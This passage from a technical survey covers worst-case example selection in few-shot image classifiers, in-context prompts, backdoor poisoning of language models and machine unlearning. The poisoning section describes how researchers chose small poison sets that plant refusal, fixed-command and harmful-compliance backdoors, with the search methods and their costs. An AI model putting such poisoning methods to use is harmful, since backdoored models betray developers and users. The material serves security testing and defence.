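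The proof uses a ball of radius rσ, called a core, around each centre. Suppose both examples lie in their cores. Any point in the first core is at most 2rσ from the first example and at least 2m − 2rσ from the second. If m is at least 2rσ, every point in the first core is closer to the first example, and the same holds for the second core. The boundary therefore misses both cores, so each centre is at least rσ from it and the error rate is at most Φ(−r).

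The argument is sound, but its proof requires m to exceed 2rσ, whereas the theorem sets m = rσ. At that distance the cores touch. If one example lies at the inner edge of its core and the other at the outer edge, the boundary can pass through a class centre, and the classifier then gets half of that class wrong. The theorem's conclusion is also impossible as stated, because the best possible boundary at m = rσ has an error rate of exactly Φ(−r), and a boundary drawn from two random examples will almost never be that good.

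The other mistake is in the opposite direction and much larger. The *squared* distance from an example to its centre, in units of σ², follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, but the proof applies a chi-square bound to r instead of r². In MetaOptNet's 2,560 dimensions, a typical example lies about 51σ from its centre (√2,560 ≈ 51), while the theorem allows for more than 2,560σ.

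With both mistakes corrected, and a standard form of the chi-square bound, the condition becomes

m ≥ 2σ√(d + 2√(dt) + 2t).

For d = 2,560 and t = 3, which gives a probability of 90%, m must be at least 105σ. The published formula gives 2,690σ. The separation the proof needs therefore grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, whereas Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it grows in direct proportion to that number.

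Even 105σ is sufficient but not necessary. The proof allows for an example that lies a full core radius from its centre in the most harmful direction, but in 2,560 dimensions a random displacement is almost entirely perpendicular to that direction. For the same model, a direct calculation of the error shows that at m = 15σ, more than 99.9% of random pairs would misclassify less than 0.2% of either class.

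One advantage of the proof is that it covers every pair of examples inside the cores, including whichever pair a search would choose. If each class has 400 candidates, m = 108σ is enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that no pair is harmful.

The theorem supports the claim that wide separation protects a classifier, but not the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that robust few-shot learning *requires* larger margins than ordinary learning. The features of real pictures also vary much more in some directions than in others, so these multiples of σ are not suitable targets for a real network.

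### The worst of 500 random tasks

Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, measured the worst case without a search. They tested each classifier on the same 500 random tasks and reported its lowest accuracy beside the average, reasoning that a user usually has to rely on a single set of examples.

Both teams tested prototypical networks on two of the same benchmarks and found similar averages, so their worst cases can be compared.

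| Benchmark | Pictures per class | Average, random tasks (Fu) | Lowest of 500 (Fu) | Average, random tasks (Agarwal) | Worst found by search (Agarwal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 54.2 | 19.8 | 53.4 | 4.7 |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 73.7 | 43.7 | 70.6 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 61.6 | 25.3 | 63.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 79.1 | 51.2 | 80.1 | 18.3 |

The difference is greater than it appears in the table. The lowest result from 500 random draws comes from a single task, which may have had difficult classes as well as poor support pictures, whereas the search figure is an average over tasks. A typical task therefore contains a support set far worse than anything in 500 random draws. The two methods' results differ most with five pictures per class, because random draws seldom contain five misleading pictures of the same class.

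Random draws give a rough estimate of how rare such sets are. On one-shot miniImageNet, Fu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 10.25 points for prototypical networks, so an accuracy of 4.7% lies 4.8 standard deviations below the mean. If accuracies were normally distributed that far out, about one set in 1.4 million would be that bad. But the normal curve is unlikely to hold so far from the mean, and the support pictures don't account for all of the spread. Each task had only 75 queries, and chance in choosing them accounts for nearly a third of the variance.

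The minimum of 500 draws is awkward to improve directly, so Fu and colleagues use the mean minus three standard deviations as a substitute. For a normal distribution, the lowest of 500 draws should be close to that value, but in practice it was often lower. On one-shot CIFAR-FS, it was lower for nine of the ten methods, in one case by 10 points, which suggests that very bad tasks are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

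Their own method is meant to make adaptation steadier. While the network learns the new classes, a penalty keeps its features for pictures from the original training classes close to what they were, and the final prediction averages four such networks. On one-shot miniImageNet, this raised the lowest accuracy among 500 draws to 40.5%, from 37.6% for the pretrained network they started with. On one-shot CIFAR-FS, it did not help. The gain on miniImageNet is small compared with the remaining gap to the search's results, and a method that helps with unlucky draws may not help with sets chosen by a search.

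### Do the same sets harm other classifiers?

Selected and altered pictures seem to differ in how well their effects carry over to another classifier. Oldewage and colleagues altered half of the support pictures in CIFAR-100 tasks, this time by larger amounts. This cut accuracy from 54.5% to 3.6% on the classifier they had used to tune the changes. The accuracy of a similar classifier, with a network trained on the same data, fell only from 40.1% to 28.9%. Just switching off the layers that adjust the first network to each task weakened the attack almost as much.

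The researchers had expected pictures tuned as a group to transfer well, because the group attack exploits how the classifier learns as well as how it processes a single picture. The group attack transferred no better than a simpler one, which alters each picture separately until the classifier misclassifies it and then puts it in the support set. Several attempts to improve the transfer, such as varying the unaltered pictures during tuning, did not make the group attack outperform the simpler one.

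By contrast, the sets of unaltered pictures that Basu and colleagues selected with one classifier lowered the accuracy of many others. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but a plausible reason is that tiny changes to pixels exploit quirks of one network, while a side view of an object misleads any network that needs a front view. Selected sets are therefore the more relevant danger for someone worried about accidents. An attacker who can only choose pictures may also have less need for access to the exact model.

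### Recent vision models

The classifiers that Agarwal and colleagues tested learned from at most a few tens of thousands of pictures. Few-shot classifiers now usually start from a network trained on many millions, which makes them more accurate on average, but they still depend heavily on the support set. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small version of DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images, to classify satellite photographs from one example per class. Accuracy ranged from below 50% to above 80% depending on the random draw of examples, an effect they call a "sampling lottery".

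Other recent work measures this variation on a smaller scale. *ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark of mollusc photographs, compares five networks, including DINOv2, on 90 random support sets at each of four sizes. The test pictures are the same 3,958 for every set, so any difference in a network's score comes from the support pictures. *Steering to the Point* (2026) adapts models that outline objects in pictures and videos, and repeats the adaptation with three draws of five labelled examples. The method helped in all 18 runs, but on one video benchmark the gain in overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied from 0.14 to 0.27. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) averages results over three random seeds for each of 11 image collections.

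None of these studies searches for the most harmful set of training examples, so how much a search could lower the accuracy of current networks remains unknown. A search would take little compute for the classifiers in *ShellfishNet*, which assign each picture to the nearest class centre.

Fine-tuned networks pose a further problem, because their accuracy depends on the training settings. On one one-shot task, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from about 20% to more than 60% as they varied the learning rates. The best settings differed from draw to draw, even among sets with the same classes. A search that kept the settings fixed might therefore label sets harmful when they only need a different learning rate. Luo and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions of networks trained with several settings. Across 50 satellite tasks, single settings gave average accuracies between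 42% and 71%, and combining nine learning-rate settings gave 70%. Using the combined prediction as the search's objective would make such errors less likely, but each trial would take nine training runs.

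## Searching over the examples in a language model's prompt

In a prompt, the slots hold demonstrations and the pool is a collection of labelled texts. Because order matters, n candidates and k slots give n!/(n − k)! possible prompts. With 50 candidates and eight slots, that is about 22 trillion prompts, compared with 537 million sets if order made no difference. A search that only replaces demonstrations never tries the same ones in a different order, so it also needs a move that swaps two positions. Eight slots have only 28 pairs, so trying these swaps adds little computation.

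Each trial runs the language model once per query. With 500 candidates, eight slots and 100 queries, one sweep takes 8 × 493 = 3,944 trials, or 394,400 model runs.

One can search for a single prompt for all queries or a separate prompt for each query. Both are realistic, because some systems keep a fixed prompt and others retrieve demonstrations that resemble each new question. Choosing the worst prompt for each query gives an average score no higher than any single prompt gives.

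Demonstrations can also interact strongly. *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning* (Li and Qiu, 2023) gives an example from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model must label positive or negative. Accuracy was 82.0% with one demonstration alone and 85.3% with another alone, but 56.0% with the two together, not far above guessing.

### Li and Qiu's search for helpful prompts

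Li and Qiu developed a search, LENS, that looks for helpful prompts. It first scores each candidate by how much it helps the model with other labelled examples. For a candidate e and an example with text x′ and correct label y′, the help is

c(e, e′) = p(y′ | e, x′) − p(y′ | x′),

the rise in the probability of the correct label when e comes before the text. A candidate's informativeness is the sum of this over a sample of examples. The search then runs as follows:

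1. Score all candidates on a small sample, discard the lower-scoring ones, and score the rest on a larger sample. Repeat until 500 remain.
2. Build eight starting prompts from informative candidates that differ from one another.
3. Make eight variants of each prompt. In some, replace the demonstration in a random slot. In the others, shuffle the order.
4. Run a trial on each of the 64 variants, using 100 validation examples, and keep the best eight.
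5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten rounds and return the best prompt.

Keeping several prompts in this way is called beam search. It makes the search less likely to get stuck, because a prompt that is fifth best now may lead to a better one later.

In step 3, the replacement is the candidate with the highest value of

informativeness − λ × (total similarity to the other demonstrations in the prompt).

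Two demonstrations count as similar if they help with the same examples. The program stored the numbers it needs in step 1, so it can choose a replacement without running the model. This is the main difference from Algorithm 1, which would run a trial on every candidate for the slot. LENS tests at most one replacement per slot in each prompt, so its final prompt may not be a local optimum. Accuracy can also fall between rounds, because the pseudocode keeps the best variants without comparing them with the prompts they came from.

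The search scores 640 prompts, which takes 64,000 model runs. The filter takes more runs. On SST-2, Li and Qiu's settings imply four rounds of about 97,000 runs each, although these runs are shorter because each prompt contains only one demonstration.

Li and Qiu tested LENS on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, with eight text-classification datasets. LENS's prompts averaged 69.8% accuracy on separate test examples, compared with 44.2% for random prompts and 50.1% for the best of 640 random prompts, chosen using 100 validation examples. Without the preference for diversity, average accuracy on three of the datasets fell from 77% to 58%.

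Accuracy on the same three datasets was 67.2% with a beam of one, 76.8% with four and 77.2% with eight, but the wider beams may have done better simply because they ran more trials. In the pseudocode, the number of variants per prompt equals the beam width, so these searches would have scored 10, 160 and 640 prompts. A fairer test would compare a beam of eight with a single-prompt search that restarts until it has also scored 640 prompts.

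To search for harmful prompts instead, the program would keep the eight variants with the lowest accuracy. The filter is harder to reverse. Li and Qiu drew prompts from the least informative candidates and got 27.4% accuracy on a four-way news task, compared with 33.6% for random prompts and 25% for guessing, so the scores can identify unhelpful demonstrations. But a filter that kept only these would probably discard the two film reviews in the example above, since each was helpful alone. A search for harmful combinations should therefore keep some individually helpful candidates, and it has less reason to require diversity.

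### Correct demonstrations that do harm

With older models, random sampling was enough to find very bad prompts. In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, Chang and Jia (2022) drew 50 prompts of four demonstrations each for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Average accuracy on SST-2 was 77.8%, but the worst prompt scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing. They rated each candidate demonstration by the average accuracy of random prompts that contained it. When they drew only from the 20 highest-rated candidates, the worst of 50 prompts scored 68.2%.

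In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited demonstrations while keeping them correct, then tested newer models with them. On SST-2, they reversed the meaning of a sentence and changed its label to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", and its label went from positive to negative. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to classify sentiment. The team averaged the results over 100 random choices of which demonstrations to edit.

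With all 32 demonstrations edited, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest models from the newer Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 families were almost unaffected. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered accuracy only mildly, so the loss didn't come merely from having fewer useful demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negated sentences leads the model to treat reversal as part of the task. This resembles the mismatches between support and query pictures that Basu and colleagues found.

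Llama-2-7B's accuracy was still 94.7% with 16 of the 32 demonstrations edited, then fell to 88.2% with 24, 72.9% with 28 and 56.9% with all 32. If natural demonstrations behave in the same way, the early replacements in a search that changes one slot at a time would have little effect on accuracy. Scoring by loss instead of accuracy would help if the model's confidence fell before its answers changed.

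Position mattered too, but differently for each model. When only four demonstrations were unedited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% if they came first and 70.1% if they came last. Llama-3.1-8B did better with them first, scoring 92.8% compared with 85.2% when they came last. A search would have to find the worst order for each model separately.

The effect was smaller on logic problems, where Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises but kept the reasoning and answers correct. Editing all eight demonstrations lowered accuracy on the hard problems from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Distracting numbers in maths demonstrations also reduced accuracy for some Llama-2 models.

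These experiments show that a prompt can be harmful even when every demonstration in it is correct. Qiu and colleagues edited their examples instead of searching a pool, so the experiments don't show whether a natural pool contains the examples for such a prompt. An ordinary collection of reviews might not contain 32 suitable negated sentences.

### The worst order of fixed demonstrations

In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) kept the demonstrations fixed and searched only over their order. With two to six demonstrations, there are at most 720 orders, so they could try them all. They used Llama-3-8B and scored most answers by their overlap with a reference answer. On one of the two tasks, more than half of the test items had an order that cut the score to half the item's average or less, and on the other, more than 80% did.

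These figures overstate what a single bad prompt can do, because the search picks an order separately for each test item, using that item's correct answer. Suppose there are 24 test items and 24 orders, and each order makes the model fail on exactly one item, a different item each time. Choosing the worst order for every item gives a score of zero, but the model answers 23 of the 24 items correctly under any single order.

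Chen and colleagues also trained the model to perform well when its demonstrations are in a bad order. A second, smaller network learned to propose orders that raised the language model's loss, while the language model learned to lower its loss on those orders. They trained on 13 tasks and tested on four others. The table gives average scores across those four tasks with four demonstrations.

| Training | Average over orders | Worst order for each item |
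|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Random shuffling | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| Against difficult orders | 63.1 | 39.6 |

Training against difficult orders thus helped on new tasks, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' training against harmful support sets did not help on new classes. This is possibly because four demonstrations have the same 24 orders in every task, while a new image class brings new pictures. After training, the gap between the average and the worst order was still more than 23 points, and the training did not address the choice of demonstrations.

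None of the studies described here runs the full replacement search for the most harmful set of natural, correctly labelled demonstrations on any model, so it is not known how low such a search could push a current model's accuracy.

### Saving model runs

Three recent methods reduce the computation needed to search over prompts. All three search for helpful demonstrations, but each could search for harmful ones if its objective were reversed.

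*Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V et al., 2025) treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a program must find the best of many options by testing as few as possible. Its method, CASE, predicts a set's accuracy by multiplying each demonstration's average similarity to the validation questions by a weight learned from the trials, then adding up the results. CASE keeps the ten sets with the highest predictions and a shortlist of five challengers. It repeatedly tests whichever of these sets would best settle which ones belong in the top ten, then updates the weights.

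On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, CASE made 480 model calls, compared with 3,619 for the earlier method EXPLORA. On TabMWP, a set of maths questions about tables, CASE made 1,420 calls and EXPLORA made 9,986. On a third dataset, CASE needed slightly more calls than EXPLORA. It used 6 to 10.5 times fewer calls than LENS. Accuracy was similar to EXPLORA's and higher than LENS's with GPT-3.5-turbo.

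With 20 validation questions per trial, 480 calls can test only 24 sets. CASE's predictions about all other sets depend on the assumption that the demonstrations' contributions add up. This is a serious limitation in a search for harmful sets, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent two demonstrations that each help alone but do harm together.

**Estimating the loss with gradients.** A language model first converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, run the model on one anchor prompt and calculate how its output would change with each of these numbers. For another prompt S, the estimate is

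output(S) ≈ output(anchor) + gradient · (embedding of S − embedding of anchor).

Every estimate is for a complete prompt, so the method doesn't have to turn fractional weights back into whole examples. After computing the gradients for each query, the program can estimate the loss of thousands of prompts with simple arithmetic. In one version, Zhang and colleagues use the estimates for forward greedy construction, which reduced computation by a factor of up to 37.7. In another, they estimate the losses of random sets and rate each demonstration by the average loss of the sets that contain it. The second version gave better results on five of six datasets.

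The reported errors are below 1% in most tests, on models with up to 34 billion parameters, but these figures are squared relative errors, so 1% means the estimate is off by about 10%. The error also grows with distance from the anchor. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the relative error before squaring rose from about 5% for the nearest prompts tested to 12% for the farthest.

A replacement search could use its current prompt as the anchor, since most of the text would stay the same. But replacing an early demonstration with a longer one would shift everything after it, which might make the estimate unreliable. A search that picks the most extreme estimates will also tend to pick those with large errors, so it should confirm its choices with real trials. The method needs gradients, which generally requires access to the model's weights.

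**Learning to make one edit.** *You Only Edit Once* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the demonstrations most similar to a query and makes at most one edit, either deleting a demonstration or replacing it with another from a shortlist. With four demonstrations and a shortlist of 16 that includes them, there are 53 options, including no change. This is close to one step of Fedorov's exchange method.

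They tried every option on TREC, where the task is to sort questions into six types. Using the correct answers to pick the best option for each query raised accuracy by 16.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.0 points for Llama-3-8B, to about 97% for both. As with the worst orders in *PEARL*, these gains overstate what one could achieve without knowing the answers. Picking the worst option from the same trials would give the most harmful single edit for each query.

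Since nobody knows the correct answers in normal use, Wen and colleagues trained a small language model to choose the edit, rewarding it whenever the larger model answered correctly. Its edits gained 7.4 and 8.2 points in the same test. With one demonstration per prompt, they raised average accuracy from 81.2% to 88.1% across three datasets and four models. They slightly reduced accuracy on a set of algebra problems.

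The editor runs no trials when in use, and it added only 11% to the running time on one TREC test. It learned only from Llama-3-8B's answers but also helped other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gained 0.3 to 4.4 points.

Llama-3-8B scored 52.8% on TREC when its only demonstration was the example most similar to the query. Accuracy fell to 23.2% when a random edit replaced that example with another from the shortlist. The replacements were natural examples and still fairly similar to the query, so damaging demonstrations were easy to find for this model.

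### When the same queries choose and score the prompt

A prompt, like a support set, usually looks more extreme on the queries that guided the search than on new ones. In *The Price of Choosing Examples*, Li and Long (2026) call this effect context overfitting and derive a limit on its size.

They compare the real search with an imaginary one that makes the same choice but scores it on fresh queries. In the imaginary search, the score differs from the true accuracy only through ordinary sampling error. The real search can have a larger error, depending on how much its choice reveals about the queries. Li and Long measure this dependence by a quantity κ. Choosing from a list of M prompts that someone fixed in advance gives a κ of at most ln M. For q queries, the average error is then at most

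√(κ / 2q),

and with 95% confidence the error in a single run is at most

√((κ + ln 20) / 2q).

Both limits apply in either direction, so they also cover searches for harmful prompts. For a fixed list, the second limit is the same as the Hoeffding limit used above for support sets. Li and Long add a way to calculate κ for more complicated searches. The amounts from successive rounds add up, and making a shortlist with the same queries also adds to κ. Changes that don't depend on the queries, such as reformatting the text, add nothing.

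The running example has four instruction templates, four rules for retrieving demonstrations and four layouts, which makes 64 prompts, and ln 64 = 4.16. With 64 queries, the average error is at most 18 percentage points and the 95% limit is 23.6 points. In a test on sorting banking questions into 77 types, the actual average errors were only 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. The limits allow for prompts that are equally good and make unrelated errors, whereas real prompts differ in quality and tend to fail on the same queries.

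For the best of 640 random prompts on 100 queries, the 95% limit on the error is 22 points. A search over demonstrations has far more possible outcomes. If it could end at any ordered choice of eight demonstrations from 500, κ is up to 49.7 and the limit rises to 51 points. As with support sets, the actual error is probably much smaller, but a low score on the queries used in the search would be weak evidence of a low score on other queries.

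Scoring the final prompt on fresh queries removes the problem, as it does for support sets, because κ is zero for that score.

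## Choosing poisoned examples and hard-to-forget data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model has learned from its training data. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which makes it do what an attacker wants. To plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, the attacker adds a few examples, called the poison set, that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Researchers usually test for this danger by drawing a fixed number of poisoned examples at random from a pool, fine-tuning the model, and measuring how often the trigger works on new inputs.

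Muhamed and colleagues tested how much a backdoor's success depends on which poisoned examples are chosen. They planted three backdoors in the language model LLaMA-3-8B. One made it refuse ordinary requests, one made it output a fixed command, and one made it agree to harmful requests. With the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, success rates across the three tasks ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples the team added. Differences between the tasks don't explain this range, because on the refusal task alone, one way of choosing nine examples from 900 gave a success rate of 2% and another gave 80%.

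A trial is now a complete fine-tuning run followed by a test. On one H200 GPU, a trial took about three minutes in a small version of each task, with two to five poisoned examples, and 40 minutes in the full version, with five or nine. These times are for tests that only measure the loss, which here is low when the model assigns a high probability to the unwanted response. Generating responses to measure the success rate took longer, about ten minutes in the small version and three hours in the full version, so the team mostly searched for sets with a low loss.

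### Why ranking single examples fails

Influence methods can avoid most of these runs by using the model's gradients to estimate how much each example would strengthen the backdoor. The attacker then picks the examples with the highest estimates. This can fail because the estimates are wrong, or because the combined effect of the examples differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Muhamed and colleagues checked the scores from TRAK, a common influence method, by fine-tuning the model with each candidate alone. The rank correlation between the scores and the fine-tuning results was 0.52 on the refusal task, 0.23 on the command task and −0.17 on the compliance task. On the compliance task, only three of TRAK's top 100 candidates were among the true top 100, whereas a random choice would have included 12 or 13.

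More accurate scores for individual examples would not have been enough, because the examples' effects on the loss do not add up. On the refusal task, the four examples with the strongest measured effects gave a success rate of 49%, while a different set of four gave 76%. Four copies of the strongest example gave 0%. If the effects added up, no other set of four distinct examples could have beaten the top four, and four copies of the strongest would have done best.

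The paper's appendix proves that ranking examples can produce a bad set even when the scores are perfect. A small version of its construction has four slots to fill from two groups of four examples. Each example in group A is worth 1 on its own. Each example in group B is worth 0.9, but every pair of B examples in the set adds another 1. Ranking selects group A, worth 4, although group B is worth 3.6 + 6 = 9.6.

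Forward greedy construction, which adds one example at a time and never removes any, also ends with group A. A replacement search that starts with group A stays there, because swapping in one B example lowers the total to 3.9. But it reaches group B from any starting set that contains two B examples.

Searching a larger pool with a flawed score can make the result worse. In tests on SmolLM-360M, a much smaller language model, enlarging the pool from 900 candidates to 50,000 raised the scores of the sets chosen with TRAK but lowered their success rate from 36% to 16%. A larger pool contains more examples whose TRAK scores are too high, and selecting by score favors them.

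### A threshold between two and four examples

Muhamed and colleagues also ran forward greedy construction with real trials. On the refusal task, the set it built had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Among random sets of four examples, 82% never triggered a refusal. Because the success rate is so often zero, the loss is a better guide for the search.

This threshold is weaker evidence of interactions than the comparison between sets of four. In these tests, the model gives the unwanted response only when that response is the most probable. So even if each example raised its probability by the same amount, the success rate could stay at zero at first and then rise quickly. Whether or not the examples interact, a test with only two poisoned examples would have made the model look safe.

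In the small version of the task, with four slots and 900 candidates, forward greedy construction takes 900 + 899 + 898 + 897 = 3,594 runs, and one sweep of a replacement search takes 4 × 897 = 3,588. Either would take one GPU about 180 hours, but the replacement search needs at least one more sweep to confirm that it has converged. In the full version, with nine slots, either method needs about 8,000 runs, which would take one GPU more than seven months.

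Neither the paper nor its appendices report a replacement search that used real fine-tuning runs. The team tested a method they call greedy coordinate descent, but it used predicted results. The main text says this method replaces one example at a time, but an appendix says it builds the set from nothing. It is therefore unknown whether replacements would improve on the forward greedy sets. SmolLM-360M would be a practical model for testing this, because a run takes about a minute and the task has only two slots. A sweep over 900 candidates would take 1,798 runs, or about 30 hours.

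### SAILS

The team's own method, SAILS, uses real trials to train a scorer, a small language model that predicts the loss a poison set will produce. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 random sets and run a trial on each.
2. Train the scorer to predict the measured loss from the text of all the examples in a set.
3. Use the scorer to rate 500,000 new sets.
4. Run trials on ten of them, eight with the best predictions and two chosen at random.
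5. Add the ten results to the scorer's training data, train it again and return to step 3.
6. When the budget runs out, return the set with the best measured loss.

The scorer takes the whole set as input, so it can learn that two examples duplicate or reinforce each other. It doesn't need access to the internals of the model under attack. It also doesn't have to identify the best set, because the final choice is based on real trials.

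Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much a round can lose by trying only the top-rated sets. If the scorer underrates the best of the 500,000 rated sets by 10 points and overrates one of the tried sets by 3 points, the best set tried is at most 13 points worse than the best set rated. The limit doesn't cover sets that the program never rated, which make up nearly all of the roughly 27 billion ways to choose four examples from 900.

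Retraining matters because the search relies on the scorer's most extreme predictions. Only ten in 500,000 sets are in that range, so 500 random sets have about a 1% chance of including one. Retraining the scorer on sets the search picked raised success by about 3 to 8 points compared with using the same number of runs on random sets.

The table gives success rates in per cent on new prompts, for the small version of each task. The influence method is TRAK combined with a measure of text similarity.

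| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, mean | 1,500 | 4 | 39 | 28 | 24 |
| Random sets, best | 1,500 | 39 | 76 | 52 | 56 |
| Influence ranking | 10 | 42 | 47 | 31 | 40 |
| Influence ranking | 1,500 | 58 | 68 | 41 | 56 |
| Forward greedy | 3,594 / 4,490 / 1,599 | 76 | 97 | 61 | 78 |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72 | 92 | 67 | 77 |
| SAILS | 3,000 | 78 | 91 | 74 | 81 |

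With 1,500 runs each, the influence ranking and random sampling had the same average. SAILS beat both by 21 points. It came close to forward greedy construction on the first two tasks with less than half the runs. On the compliance task, where the two budgets were nearly equal, SAILS was 6 points ahead, which could be due to chance in a test of this size. The SAILS figures also come from the strongest version tested on each task, so they slightly overstate the method's performance.

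Greedy coordinate descent on the scorer's predictions had mixed results. Compared with rating many random sets and trying the best, it raised success from 67% to 72% on the refusal task and from 88% to 92% on the command task, but lowered it from 62% to 54% on the compliance task. In some tests, a more aggressive search found sets with better predicted scores, but actual success fell below 10%.

SAILS also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the team could fine-tune only through a company's online service. With two poisoned examples and a search budget of 200 runs, it reached 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random pairs. The 72% is probably slightly too high because it is the best test score among ten final sets.

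### Changing the model or the training procedure

A scorer trained on small runs remained useful for large ones. After about 1,500 small runs, Muhamed and colleagues needed only ten full-scale runs to find sets with an average success rate of 69%. Choosing the best of 120 random sets took the same amount of computation and gave an average of 52%.

The chosen sets themselves transferred less well to other models. The team tested ten sets that SAILS had selected for LLaMA-3-8B on nine other models, alongside ten random sets. The best SAILS set produced a lower loss than the best random set in 16 of 27 comparisons, when chance would give 13 or 14. The hard image tasks that Basu and colleagues selected with one classifier transferred to other classifiers much more reliably.

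Success also depends on how the model is trained. The main experiments computed each update from all the data, which makes a trial repeatable. Developers usually use small random batches instead. With small batches, the SAILS sets still did better on average than the influence sets, but the results varied considerably between runs.

When the team doubled the clean data and used all of it in every update, success fell to 0% on all three tasks. With the same doubled data but small batches, some runs still reached 71%, so testing only the full-data updates would have misled a defender into concluding that extra clean data removes the backdoor. The team also did not search again after doubling the clean data, so the 0% applies only to sets chosen for the original amount.

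### What tests with random poison sets miss

On the refusal task, a random poison set succeeds only 4% of the time on average, and a defender who tries ten random sets has about a 14% chance of seeing all ten score zero. Yet a search of 1,500 runs can find a set of the same size that succeeds 72% of the time against the same model. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that such a search costs $75 to $150 in rented computing. Testers who claim that a model withstands a certain number of poisoned examples should therefore state how they chose the examples and how many runs that took.

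The 72% doesn't predict what an outside attacker would achieve. To run useful trials, an attacker needs a close copy of the victim's model, clean data and training procedure. The tests above suggest that a wrong guess about any of these can remove much of the advantage. Defenders have all three, so they can search for their own worst case more accurately than most attackers. The team did not test whether existing defences, such as filters for suspicious training data, would catch the chosen sets.

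### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Poisoned examples also interact with the clean data around them, which these searches keep fixed. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some poison sets do almost nothing alone but create a backdoor once clean data is added. In one experiment, the backdoor was answering in German when the prompt contained a trigger. The language model Qwen3-8B never did this after fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. When the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it. Training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps still produced no German answers.

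The same effect appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison set was 500 pictures of some of the digits, each with a mark and the same wrong label. The classifier then gave that label to 9.8% of marked pictures of the other digits. Adding 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled pictures of the poisoned digits raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase depended on the kind of clean data, not just the amount.

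Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poison set, the trigger always appears together with the task, so the data don't show which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In their simplified regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

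L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c.

With the team's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%. Even with unlimited clean data, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/p), so a very small poison set stays weak. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples. The formula doesn't explain why a large enough poison set sometimes works without any clean data.

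Clean data may strengthen a backdoor up to a point and weaken it after that, which could reconcile this result with the finding that doubling the clean data removed a backdoor. In that experiment, Muhamed and colleagues had already mixed their few poisoned examples with 100 or 200 clean ones, which may have supplied all the contrast the model needed. Clarke and colleagues also saw the attack's success fall again when clean data became so plentiful that the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

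The result casts doubt on another conclusion about SAILS. Giving the scorer information about the clean data barely improved its predictions, and Muhamed and colleagues took this as a sign that a poison set's effect depends mainly on its own content. But every set in a task was paired with the same clean data, so the scorer had no differences to learn from. A search result applies to the clean data used in its trials, and a defender who fine-tunes a model on a suspicious batch alone could wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

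### Searching for data that is hard to forget

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of certain training examples, called the forget set, from a trained model. A company might need to do this when someone asks it to delete their data. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without those examples. Faster methods adjust the existing model to approximate the retrained one.

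Tests of unlearning methods usually use random forget sets, and the particular set drawn can affect the conclusions. *OFMU* (2025) compared six methods on a language model with five random forget sets and found that some methods' rankings changed between sets.

In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the set of training examples that is hardest to unlearn. Such a set is far too large for a search that replaces one example at a time. A tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 5,000 images, so trying each of the other 45,000 in place of each one would take 225 million trials per sweep.

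Instead, they gave each training example zᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 if not, and solved an optimisation problem with two levels. The lower level produces an unlearned model θ(w) by minimising

Σ [(1 − wᵢ) ℓ(θ; zᵢ) − wᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)],

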